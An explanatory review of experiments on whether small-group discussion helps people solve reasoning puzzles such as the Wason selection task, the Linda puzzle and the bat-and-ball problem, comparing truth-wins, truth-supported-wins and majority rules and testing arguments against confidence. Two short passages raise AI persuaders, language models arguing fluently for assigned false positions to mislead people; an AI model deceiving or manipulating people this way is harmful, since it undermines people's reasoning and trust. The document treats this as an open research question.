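# Whether small-group discussion lets sound arguments prevail, among people and against AI persuaders

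## What is compared when groups and individuals solve the same task

Research on group problem solving tests whether people reach better answers by discussing a problem than by working separately. Psychologists have made this comparison since at least 1932, when M. E. Shaw published a study of individuals and small groups working on complex problems. On some problems, one person who has found the answer can persuade everyone else, while on others the group does about as well as a majority vote would have, or worse. The results vary greatly, depending heavily on the kind of problem and on what the researcher compares the group with.

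A large part of the evidence comes from one puzzle, the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. Someone proposes a rule: every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four? (It is worth settling on an answer before reading on.)

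The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule covers only vowels. The 4 is also irrelevant, though this is harder to see, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. A common mistake is to pick A and 4, the two cards that match the words of the rule.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains 500 group conversations about this puzzle, nearly all among paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Groups averaged about three people. Each person chose cards alone, discussed the choice in a chat box for about five minutes, and then chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 11% to 33%. In 18 pilot groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*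 (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists earlier experiments with comparable gains (9% for individuals against 50% for groups, and 20% against 63%). In the best-known earlier experiment, by Moshman and Geil (1998), groups reached 70% or more. Discussion helps on this puzzle, but how much it helps seems to depend on who is talking and how hard they try. Karadzhov and colleagues attribute the shorter Mechanical Turk conversations to less dedicated participants.

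### What each step of the experiment can show

The usual experiment has people answer alone, discuss the problem, and answer again. Sometimes they then solve a new problem alone.

The first solo round records what each person believed before the discussion. Some studies skip this round and compare different people working alone and in groups. In their first study, Massolo and colleagues had 119 Argentinian students judge eight syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) alone, while another 120 judged them in groups of three to five. The groups got 6.07 right on average and the individuals 5.70, although the groups did not do better on every type of syllogism. This design cannot show whether a successful group worked out the answer or included someone who already had it. The reported significance test also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it counts each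 of the 120 group members as a separate observation even though everyone in a group shared one answer.

In the discussion round, some researchers require a consensus and others let each member privately submit a revised answer. Requiring consensus can hide members who still disagree. Private revisions show who changed their answer, but researchers must then decide what counts as agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the DeliData groups using two definitions. In 24% of groups, all members agreed when silent members were counted by their last recorded choice. The figure was 57% when only members who had posted a message were counted. Under the stricter count, which included silent members, 11% of groups agreed on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones.

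A second solo round tests whether members keep the group's answer when they work alone again. In their second study, Massolo and colleagues took 115 other students through all three rounds and scored how far their answers followed logical validity. The average rose from 1.42 alone to 2.25 in groups, then fell to 1.83 alone, so the students kept about half of the gain. However, they were judging the same eight syllogisms for the third time, so some may only have remembered what the group had decided, and practice may also account for part of the gain. People sometimes correct themselves without any discussion. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports pilot studies in which around 5% of participants changed their minds merely while writing out a justification, a small effect compared with the gains on the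 selection task.

The new problem at the end deals with the worry about memory. Researchers call success on it transfer: solving a new problem of the same structure alone after having discussed the first one. Trouche and colleagues used this puzzle for the discussion:

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

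Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The right answer is "yes", because a married person is looking at an unmarried person whether or not she is. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Afterwards each participant got two new problems. In one, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one, and the question is whether someone without a dog lives just below someone with a dog. The structure is the same, with the third-floor resident in Linda's place, and the answer is again "yes". The other problem looks similar, with three people at a market looking at one another, but its answer is "cannot be determined". Participants had to get both right, so someone who had learnt only to answer "yes" would fail.

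Transfer to new problems is good evidence that people learnt something general, but weaker evidence that they learnt it by listening to arguments. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced the face-to-face group with competitive auctions built around the selection task. Participants learnt as much as members of ordinary groups do and applied what they learnt to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information.

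### When a right answer can be shown to be right

The card puzzle and the Linda puzzle are both intellective tasks, which means that someone can demonstrate the correct answer using rules or knowledge the group shares. In a judgmental task, no answer can be demonstrated to the group as correct. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin introduced this distinction. A jury's verdict is the standard example of a judgmental task, even though it is not a matter of taste. The defendant either did it or didn't, but the evidence often gives no juror the means to prove the answer to the others, as Levine and Smith (2013) point out in *Group Cognition*.

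Demonstrability is the degree to which a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for it in 1986, which another well-known puzzle illustrates. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, because if the ball costs *x*, the pair costs *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

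1. The group shares a system of concepts for working out the answer. Here that is ordinary arithmetic.
2. The members have enough information to reach the answer within that system. The two facts about the prices are enough.
3. Members who have not solved the problem can recognise a correct solution when someone puts it to them. A person who said 10 cents can still add $1.05 and $0.05.
4. A member who has the correct answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others why it is correct.

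The fourth condition excludes lucky guessers, who have the right answer but cannot defend it. When Trouche and colleagues gave the Linda puzzle to 215 people online, 28 correctly answered "yes", but nine of them gave muddled reasons, such as that Linda was looking at Patrick and Patrick isn't married. A researcher who scored only the answers would have sent those nine into discussions as people who knew the solution, and might then have blamed the group for not listening to them.

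Group members may also have goals that conflict with finding or sharing the right answer. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the business scholar Nate Meikle says that a person at work may want the right answer but want to please the boss more. Levine and Smith add that rivals have good reason to keep a correct answer to themselves.

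Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a continuum. Algebra and puzzles with an "of course!" solution lie near the intellective end, where groups tend to follow a rule called "truth wins", adopting the correct answer if at least one member holds it. Vocabulary, general knowledge and analogy questions also have correct answers, but these are less obvious once stated. A lone member who is right about the meaning of a rare word may be unable to prove it to the others, so the usual pattern is "truth-supported wins", which requires at least two members to hold the correct answer. At the judgmental end, which includes mock jury decisions and questions of attitude, groups often follow "majority wins", adopting whichever answer most members held before discussion.

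One task can also mix the two. In Laughlin's rule-induction experiments, a group tries to discover a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", by proposing cards and learning whether each one fits. Any member can demonstrate whether a proposed rule fits the cards seen so far. When several rules still fit, no one can demonstrate which to test next, and groups often follow the majority. A correct rule still tends to prevail, because no later card can refute it.

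The same problem can be more demonstrable for some people than for others, because the third and fourth conditions concern the group's members. The bat and ball problem is highly demonstrable among adults who can add decimals, and much less so among children who can't.

### Four standards for a group

Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, sums up decades of experiments by saying that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. "Better than individuals" can mean at least four things. Suppose three people each work alone on the same ten problems. Ann solves numbers 1 to 6, Ben solves 1, 2, 3 and 7, and Cara solves only 1 and 2.

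| Standard | How to compute it | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | Mean of the three solo scores | 4 |
| Best member | Highest solo score (Ann's) | 6 |
| Majority of a simulated group | Problems that at least two of the three solved | 3 |
| Truth wins | Problems that at least one of the three solved | 7 |

If the three now discuss the problems and get five right, the group has done better than its average member and better than a vote would have. It has also done worse than Ann would have alone, and missed two problems that at least one member had solved.

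A group can beat its average member by deferring to its stronger members. Beating the best member is a much stronger result, which psychologists call an assembly bonus, and it requires members either to fill one another's gaps or to produce something new together. A simulated group combines the answers of people who never talked to each other, and its majority answer shows what a vote without discussion would have achieved. If real groups do no better than that, discussion added nothing beyond a vote. Truth wins is the most demanding of the four comparisons, because it assumes that the group adopts the correct answer whenever any member has it. On a single right-or-wrong problem, it matches the best member's score. The two can differ only over a series of problems, as they do here because Ben solved number 7 and Ann did not.

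The DeliData figures look quite different under each standard. The average member began at 11%. If solvers fall at random into groups of three, at least two members are right in about 3% of groups (3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³), and at least one is right in about 30% (1 − 0.89³). The 33% after discussion is three times the average, around ten times what a vote would give, and close to the truth-wins level. The match with truth wins is partly a coincidence, because groups failed to spread many of the correct answers they started with but found others that no member had started with. Where exactly one member had started out right, that member convinced at least one other in only 35% of discussions, far short of truth wins. Among groups that finished with at least one correct answer, 43.8% had nobody who was right at the start.

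The scoring rule affects the result nearly as much as the standard of comparison. Karadzhov and colleagues report that 64% of groups improved on their members' average solo score, with a quarter of a point for each card a person correctly turns or leaves. Someone who first picks A and 4 scores 0.5. If the discussion persuades that person to turn only the A, the score rises to 0.75, but the answer is still wrong. Of the 100 groups that Shao rescored, 41% improved when only the exact pair of cards counted, and 77% did under a measure that rewards partial overlap. Neither percentage measures whether a group beat its best member.

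Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, gave rule-induction problems to four-person groups and to sets of four people working separately. They ranked the individuals in each set so that groups could be compared with each rank. The groups performed like the second-best individual at finding correct rules and like the best at avoiding rules that the evidence had already ruled out, so they were apparently better at rejecting wrong rules than at finding correct ones.

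### Where AI changes the question

In nearly all of this research, people argue with others of similar skill. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the arguments for wrong answers came from earlier participants who had given those answers themselves, such as one who reasoned that the ball must cost 10 cents because the bat costs a dollar. Such arguments are usually thin, and nobody had tried to improve them. An AI persuader, a language model instructed to argue for an assigned position whether true or false, can defend a false claim fluently and at length, and experiments have found such models persuasive. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions require that members can recognise a correct answer, but not that they can see through a skilful argument for an incorrect one. This may hardly matter for the bat-and-ball problem, since anyone can check the sum. But many disputed claims lie nearer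 the judgmental end, where no such check is available, and it is an open question whether members who have heard a persuasive falsehood would talk each other out of it or spread it to the rest of the group.

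## How one member with the right answer convinces a group

Truth wins, truth-supported wins and majority wins predict very different results when few people can solve a problem alone. Suppose each of *n* members has a probability *p* of being right before the discussion, independently of the others. Under truth wins, the group fails only if everyone starts out wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Under truth-supported wins, it also fails if exactly one member starts out right, which has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Under majority wins, the group succeeds only if more than half the members start out right.

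| Rule | Probability that the group is right | Five members, p = 0.09 | Six members, p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 38% | 43% |
| Truth-supported wins | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ | 7% | 10% |
| Majority wins | C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. A three-to-three split in a group of six counts as a failure here.

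### Groups that solve the problem when no member has

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave the selection task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, which is the solo success rate in the table, compared with 75% of the groups (15 of 20). The truth-wins rule, the most generous of the three, predicts only about eight successful groups.

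Some of the excess could be luck. Three of the 32 individuals solved the task, and a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of *p*. If the true solo rate had been between 21% and 24%, truth wins would have predicted the 75% that Moshman and Geil observed. With a true rate of 22%, a sample of 32 would contain three or fewer solvers about 6% of the time. That is unlikely but plausible, especially since other studies of this puzzle have found solo rates near 20%.

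Better evidence comes from groups whose members answered alone first. Massolo and Traversi note in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos* that three teams (Moshman and Geil, Maciejovsky and Budescu, and Boku, Yama and Mercier) reported groups that reached the right answer although no member had given it beforehand. Under truth wins, such groups could not have reached the right answer, whatever the value of *p*.

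Moshman and Geil concluded that the members were reasoning together rather than copying one another or giving in to pressure, and the starting answers support this. About nine people in ten were wrong at the outset, so pressure to conform would usually have favoured a wrong answer, and some groups started with no correct answer to copy. Writing down a wrong answer first does not seem to have stopped people from changing their minds. Of the groups that began talking immediately, 70% succeeded, so those whose members had first answered alone must have done slightly better to bring the overall figure to 75%.

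An answer that looks wrong also appears to spread poorly through copying. In *Argumentation and the diffusion of counter-intuitive beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

A group can piece together the answer to the selection task because different members can get different parts of it right. Suppose one member turns A, 4 and 7, and another turns only the A. Both are wrong, but the first has seen that the 7 matters and the second has seen that the 4 doesn't. If each can explain that part to the other, both will end up with A and 7. Even a group whose members all start with the same wrong answer can reach the right one if someone questions it. In a conversation that Karadzhov and colleagues reproduce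 from DeliData, three participants start with the same wrong answer. Someone then suggests looking at a different solution, and five messages later the group has settled on the correct cards.

Karadzhov and colleagues labelled all 14,003 messages in the corpus by what they contributed, then compared groups that found the answer without an initial solver with groups that had a solver from the start. In the groups that started without a solver, 43.8% of messages dealt with reasons, against 37.8% in the others, and 17.3% prompted other members without adding information, against 14.4%. A smaller share only proposed cards (30.4% against 35.7%). These differences are modest, and some would arise anyway, since a person who already has the answer will tend to propose it. The comparison also leaves out groups that started without a solver and failed, which may have argued just as much.

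### Which rule fits which problem

Laughlin spent much of his career testing which of these rules best described groups' answers. He and Ellis found in 1986 that the "truth wins" rule fitted best on mathematical problems, whereas a mock jury may need two thirds of its members to agree beforehand.

Different studies used different people, so the rule might depend on the group rather than the task. To check this, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, gave the same groups two tests. The 501 participants, all female high school students, took both tests alone and then again, either in groups of four or, as a control, individually. One was the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them (for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese"). The other was the Otis test,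 a general test of mental ability.

On the word puzzles, the groups followed "truth wins", which makes sense because someone who hears "cheese" can quickly check it against the three words. On the Otis test, groups usually adopted the correct answer when three or four members had it, and discussion helped somewhat when two or none did. But a student who alone had the right answer faced strong pressure to give it up. Discussion hurt that student, even though the question had a correct answer and the same four people had recognised lone correct answers on the word puzzles.

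### When a group beats the best individual

A group usually needs a problem with several steps to beat the best individual, because different people can then supply different steps. Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problems are an example. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order, and the solver tries to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, receives the answer in letters, guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right.

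A solver who begins by adding all ten letters learns much more than one who begins with A + B, where many codes will fit the reply. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the reply to the ten-letter sum must be the letter for 4 followed by the letter for 5. Adding the letter for 5 to itself then gives 10, which reveals the letters for 1 and 0. Few people may think of this opening, but anyone who can add can see why it works once somebody explains it.

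*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) compared groups of two to five with equal numbers of people working separately. Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best individuals. Groups of three did as well as the larger ones. Pairs needed more trials than trios, and Scientific American reported that they performed no better than two people working apart. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found that trios also outperformed the best individuals on cryptarithmetic, a related puzzle in which letters replace the digits of a sum.

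These experiments compared each group with the best performer, identified afterward, among an equal number of other people working alone. This is a fair estimate of how the group's own best member would have done alone, and a demanding standard. On Laughlin's rule-induction problems, where several hypotheses can fit the evidence for a long time, groups found correct rules only as well as the second-best individual. The letters-to-numbers result therefore seems to depend on how easily members can check each step.

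### Twenty-four groups judging syllogisms

A lone correct member ought to have an advantage on logic problems, since a syllogism's validity does not depend on opinion. Massolo and Traversi tested this with the 115 Argentinian students from the three-round study described earlier. The students formed 24 groups of four or five. The share of correct judgements was 71% when students worked alone, 78% in groups, and 76% when they worked alone again.

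Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" describes these groups best. They report that it accounts for 78.64% of the 192 group answers, against 77.08% for "truth-supported wins" and 69.27% for "majority wins". The first two figures differ by only three answers, and they omit the failures that truth-supported wins correctly predicts, because they count only correct group answers. In eleven cases, exactly one member had answered correctly when working alone, and the group adopted that member's answer in only three. In one other case, no member had been right, and the group was wrong too. If correctly predicted failures count as well, the frequencies that Massolo and Traversi publish give 157 matches for truth-supported wins and 152 for truth wins.

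In the groups of five, success rose steadily with the number of members who had started out right:

| Members right alone (of five) | Group answers | Correct group answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 35 |
| 4 | 51 | 46 |
| 3 | 31 | 23 |
| 2 | 23 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A majority vote would have produced about as many correct answers as discussion did. Across all 24 groups, most members had been right on their own 144 times, and the group had been evenly split 13 times. Voting, with ties settled by a coin toss, would therefore have given 150 or 151 correct answers, and the groups gave 151. Discussion sometimes overturned a wrong majority, with two correct members persuading three incorrect ones in 14 of 23 cases. But the groups lost this advantage by getting 19 answers wrong that most members had got right alone, including three that all five had got right.

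The kind of syllogism also mattered. In the first study by Massolo and colleagues, which compared separate individuals and groups, accuracy on valid syllogisms was 68% for individuals and 81% for groups, while on invalid ones it was 74% for individuals and 70% for groups. The trouble was with invalid arguments whose conclusions people already believed. One has the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concludes that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true, but the premises could also hold in a world where every writer was a famous woman. To prove the argument invalid, someone has to think of that world and convince the others that it counts. Massolo and Traversi suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for situations that fit it, and that a group is more likely to find one because more people are looking.

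### Size and variety in the online discussions

DeliData is much larger than any of these experiments, and its groups ranged from two to five people. While 35% of lone solvers won someone over, the group talked someone out of a correct answer in 4% of all discussions, but the two percentages have different bases. If solvers were distributed across groups at random, only about 150 of the 500 groups would have contained one, so those 20 discussions (4%) would be roughly one in eight of the groups where this could have happened.

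With each card worth a quarter point, Karadzhov and colleagues found an average gain of 0.10 in pairs and 0.14 in groups of three or more. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) examined the same conversations to see why. Pairs did worse than larger groups (p = 0.03), but no size differed reliably from the next one up. The number of different answers that members had submitted beforehand predicted the gain better than group size did. Once the analysis included the number of answers, adding group size did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.81). Larger groups apparently help mainly because they are more likely to contain people who disagree.

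More surprisingly, variety also predicted the gain better than whether anyone had started with the right answer. Variety had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.001), but having a solver did not (p = 0.079). The gain is an average over all members, though, and a member who starts with the right answer can't improve, so in a group of three with one solver, only the other two can add to it. The result therefore doesn't mean that a group would do better to swap its solver for someone with a different wrong answer. Karadzhov and colleagues checked for a related problem by removing the nine groups in which more than half the members had started out right. Their results held, but the check kept every group of three or more with only one solver.

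Groups that mentioned more distinct solutions also gained more (a correlation of 0.28), while the length of the conversation was less closely related to gains (0.10). In groups that began with little variety, asking for reasons was more strongly correlated with a wider range of solutions (0.41) than asking which cards people wanted (0.26). Messages that only managed the conversation, such as a suggestion to compare answers, had no such relationship. These results don't show that asking "why?" more often would help a group, because nobody assigned the groups to ask more or fewer questions. Longer conversations also have room for more questions and more solutions, which could account for part of the correlation between the two.

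### Why the online groups gained less

DeliData's 33% success rate after discussion is well below the 50% to 75% in the other experiments with groups. Group size partly explains the gap. If 11% of people solve the task alone, the truth-wins model predicts success for about 30% of groups of three, but for 44% to 50% of groups of five or six. The scoring also differs. DeliData counts each person's final answer, while Moshman and Geil counted one answer per group. If only one member of a three-person group learnt the answer, DeliData's scoring would count that group as a third of a success.

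The online discussions were also brief. A typical one had 28 messages of fewer than nine words each, or about 240 words in total. In the 100 groups that Shao rescored, about a fifth of participants never posted. A silent solver cannot convince anyone, and when listeners are silent, the solver can't tell what they still find unclear. Karadzhov and colleagues had already excluded conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active participants, 160 in all, so paid strangers in an ordinary chat room might do even worse.

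Typing is probably not the main obstacle. The university volunteers in the pilot also typed, and their success rate was 57%, above the roughly 47% expected under truth wins for groups of their size. With only 18 groups the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people who care about a problem can do well by typing. A proper test would randomly assign similar people to meet in person or type.

### How much people expect from discussion

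Most people do not expect discussion to help much on the selection task. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies in which participants solved the task and then estimated how well individuals and groups perform on it. The samples came from the United States, India and Japan, and included European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much better groups do, and people still did so after hearing the correct answer explained, and even after solving the problem in a group.

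The size of the error depends on the groups in question. A guess that a third of people will be right after discussion is far too low for Moshman and Geil's groups but almost exactly right for DeliData's. Still, it is striking that psychologists of reasoning made the same mistake as everyone else, since some of the evidence came from their own field. Mercier and colleagues warn that such low expectations could keep people from using institutions that depend on discussion well, from work teams to deliberative assemblies. A manager who expects little from a meeting may call a quick vote instead, which would usually produce the wrong answer on a problem like the selection task.

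## Whether arguments or confidence change members' minds

A member who wins over a group that began with the wrong answer may have given the others a good reason, or may only have sounded sure. The two are hard to tell apart, because people with the right answer tend to be more confident as well. Trouche and colleagues designed four experiments to separate them. Under what they call the argument explanation, groups do well because correct members can give better reasons. Under the confidence explanation, groups adopt the answer of whoever is most certain, and do well only because that person is often right. The two accounts make different predictions:

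| Situation | Argument explanation | Confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads a sound argument that gives no sign of the writer's confidence | Many readers change their minds | Few readers change their minds |
| People hold the same wrong answer with different degrees of confidence | Their confidence need not matter | The most confident are the hardest to move |
| The correct member is less confident than someone who is wrong | The group adopts the correct answer | The group adopts the wrong answer |
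| Members later face a similar problem alone | Many can solve it | They do no better than before |

There is some reason to doubt that confidence alone changes members' minds on puzzles like the selection task. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never talked to each other and took the more confident member's answer each time. On a perceptual task, this reproduced the advantage that real pairs have over individuals. But when most participants were wrong, the same rule gave worse answers than the better member would have given alone, because confidence tracked how common an answer was rather than whether it was correct. Most people get the selection task wrong, so groups that followed their most confident member should gain little from talking.

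### The effect of one written argument

In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 42 students in Paris worked through the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of the bat-and-ball problem and two others that also have a tempting wrong answer. After each problem, the student read a randomly chosen argument from an earlier participant and could then change the answer. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long and complex. They were printed, so readers had no tone of voice to go by, and none contained phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess".

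Students who had answered wrongly switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for it. Those who had answered correctly never switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong answer. These 35 cases came from only 23 students, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

In the second experiment, Trouche and colleagues repeated the test online with the Linda puzzle and asked the 215 participants how confident they were before they read an argument. They removed the nine people who had said "yes" for a muddled reason and the 21 who had said "no" or given an unusual reason for "cannot be determined". Of the 166 who remained with the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after one argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer properly. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched.

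More confident people were no less likely to change their minds. Among those who were wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, against 36% of the less confident half, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Trouche and colleagues split the same people by how good they thought their reason was, 46% of the more satisfied half switched, against 30% of the less satisfied half, which is the opposite of what the confidence explanation predicts. These people were generally sure of their answers. The confidence rating they chose most often was the highest one, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about".

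Three control experiments dealt with other ways of reading this result:

- Sixty people read an argument for each side instead of one argument against their own answer. Of the 50 who had started with a wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one.
- The experimenters might have picked an unusually good argument, so in another control they drew five at random for each side. Of 83 people who were wrong, 41 switched. The success rates of the five arguments ranged from 33% to 63%, and the argument from the main experiment turned out to be the second weakest of the six.
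- Readers might have responded to the sound of the argument and not to its logic. Trouche and colleagues therefore changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. Now "cannot be determined" is correct, and the old argument for "yes" is invalid. It moved one person in 26.

The last control rules out the idea that people switch to whatever sounds logical, but it is a fairly easy test. The old argument relies on Patrick being unmarried, which plainly doesn't help to show that two married people are involved, so a reader could reject it without thinking carefully.

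Across the main experiment and the two controls that kept the original question, none of the 44 people who had solved the Linda puzzle gave up the right answer. With so few people, the true rate of giving it up could still be as high as about 7%. Anyone who has solved the puzzle has also probably noticed that Linda's status is unknown and seen why that doesn't matter, so an argument that only points this out is nothing new to them. The result is good evidence that people who understand a problem can resist the usual mistake, but it can't show how they would respond to a false argument they had never considered, such as one a language model wrote to mislead them.

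### Confidence and argument face to face

More than half of the people who were wrong in the first two experiments ignored the sound argument. A printed sheet can't answer questions, so conversation might persuade more of them. But people in a conversation can also see and hear how confident a speaker is, and that confidence might sway them more than the argument does.

In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students solved the Linda puzzle alone, discussed it in 25 groups of three to five until they agreed, and then worked alone on new problems. After exclusions, 22 groups with 87 members remained. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer, including five in which all the other members had disagreed with that person. Three more groups reached the right answer although no member had started with it.

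The score is perfect partly because Trouche and colleagues excluded one group that gave the "wrong" answer even though it included a solver. Its members had understood the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers or people in civil unions. That is a defensible reason to exclude the group, and counting it as a failure would lower the result only to 11 of 12.

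In seven of the 11 groups, a correct member was also the most confident, so both arguments and confidence would predict success. Only the other four, where someone who was wrong was surer, can separate the two explanations, and the correct member won in all of them. (There were six such groups when the students rated their reasons instead of their answers.) Four groups are too few to settle much alone, but following the surest member would have produced about seven correct groups out of 22, and 14 were actually correct.

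The transfer results are harder to explain by confidence, because a confident tone might get someone to say "yes" about Linda but wouldn't teach them to solve a new puzzle about dogs on different floors. After the discussion, 39% of the students solved both new problems, although only 22% had solved the single original one. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the original answer, 31 solved both. Nineteen of the 55 had already solved the original puzzle alone, so even if all 19 succeeded again, at least 12 of the 36 whom discussion had won over must have learnt the method.

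Children might be more easily impressed by confidence, or worse at explaining themselves. The fourth experiment tested this with 151 French ten- and eleven-year-olds, who worked on three arithmetic problems. Each problem had two versions, so that a child could discuss one and later solve the other alone. One version of each went as follows:

- Three birds take 30 minutes to fly around a mountain. How long do four birds take? (30 minutes, but many children say 40.)
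- A book is 33rd from the left on a shelf and 44th from the right. How many books are there? (76, because adding the two numbers counts the book twice.)
- A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. What is the profit? (€20, but many say €10.)

| Problem | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Groups with a solver that adopted the right answer |
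|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Books | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

On the birds and books problems, the correct child was not the most confident in 12 group discussions, and 11 of those ended with the right answer. On the stamp problem, the correct child was not the most confident in seven groups, and only four of those got it right. In four groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than the supporters of another answer, and only one of those groups ended with the right answer.

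Children who had heard the right answer in their group, or had found it themselves, later solved new versions of the three problems 63%, 56% and 44% of the time. After an experimenter had explained the solution to the whole class, the rates were 57%, 55% and 57%, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. Children's explanations to each other may therefore be nearly as useful as an adult's if someone in the group has the answer. Among all children who discussed the problems, including those in groups where nobody had the answer, the rates were 23% to 39%.

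### What people learn from answers without reasons

If arguments persuade people, those who can see each other's answers but can't discuss them should learn much less than those who can. Claidière and colleagues tested this in a classroom experiment, giving the Linda and bat-and-ball puzzles to 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone for about four minutes, recording an answer at regular intervals. Then students in six groups could talk with the people sitting around them, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answer sheets.

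In the groups that talked, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour, even when only two of 14 students, or three of 24, had started with it. Most of their classmates were confident in their own answers, and the most common confidence rating among those who were wrong was ten out of ten. In the silent groups, the share of correct answers grew no faster than it had while people worked alone. In one group that talked, nobody started with the right answer, and the group never found it.

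Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, found a different result about silent copying. They gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 100 people at computers, in five sessions of 20. Each person answered every question five times and earned money for each correct response. In one session nobody saw anyone else's answers. In the other four, participants were linked in networks, each with a different pattern of connections, and from the second round on they could see their neighbours' earlier answers. Right answers spread from round to round in three of the four networks. The exception was a network of tight clusters, which may have had too few links between distant members.

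But on the next question, people in the networks were no more likely to answer correctly on their first attempt than people who had worked in isolation. Although they had just seen that their first thought was wrong and switched to a better answer, they trusted their first thought again. Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias".

It is unclear why seeing answers helped here and not in Lyon. Money may be part of the reason, since people paid for each correct response have a motive to reconsider a neighbour's odd-looking number. All three questions also have numerical answers that are easy to check. Someone who sees "5 cents" can do the sum, but seeing "yes" on the Linda puzzle gives no hint about why. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the silent students in Lyon made little progress on the bat-and-ball problem too.

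The lack of learning on the network also conflicts less with the Swiss experiment than it seems to. The Swiss students had to reuse a particular method, which was to consider both the case where an unknown person belongs to a category and the case where they don't. No such method connects the bat-and-ball problem to the one about lily pads doubling on a lake, so people could carry over only a general habit of distrusting their first answer. That is a lot to expect from a few minutes of looking at other people's numbers. Each network also had only one session of 20 people, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) found that when people had to infer a general rule, information from others reduced their own effort but could still help them understand.

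Claidière and colleagues also tested whether numbers or authority could change people's minds without an argument. They told some online participants that 45 of 50 earlier people had answered "yes" to the Linda puzzle. None of those who had started with the usual wrong answer switched. When participants also saw an argument for each side, 62% switched if they were told that most earlier people had said "yes", and 47% if they were told that only five had, a difference that could be due to chance.

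Authority had more effect. When the experimenters stated that "yes" was correct without giving the argument, 39% of people accepted it. When they also gave the argument, 78% did. But only seven of the 22 people who accepted the bare statement could explain it, compared with 25 of 40 who had seen the argument. When Claidière and colleagues showed the others' faulty explanations to 35 new people who had the wrong answer, only one came to understand the correct answer.

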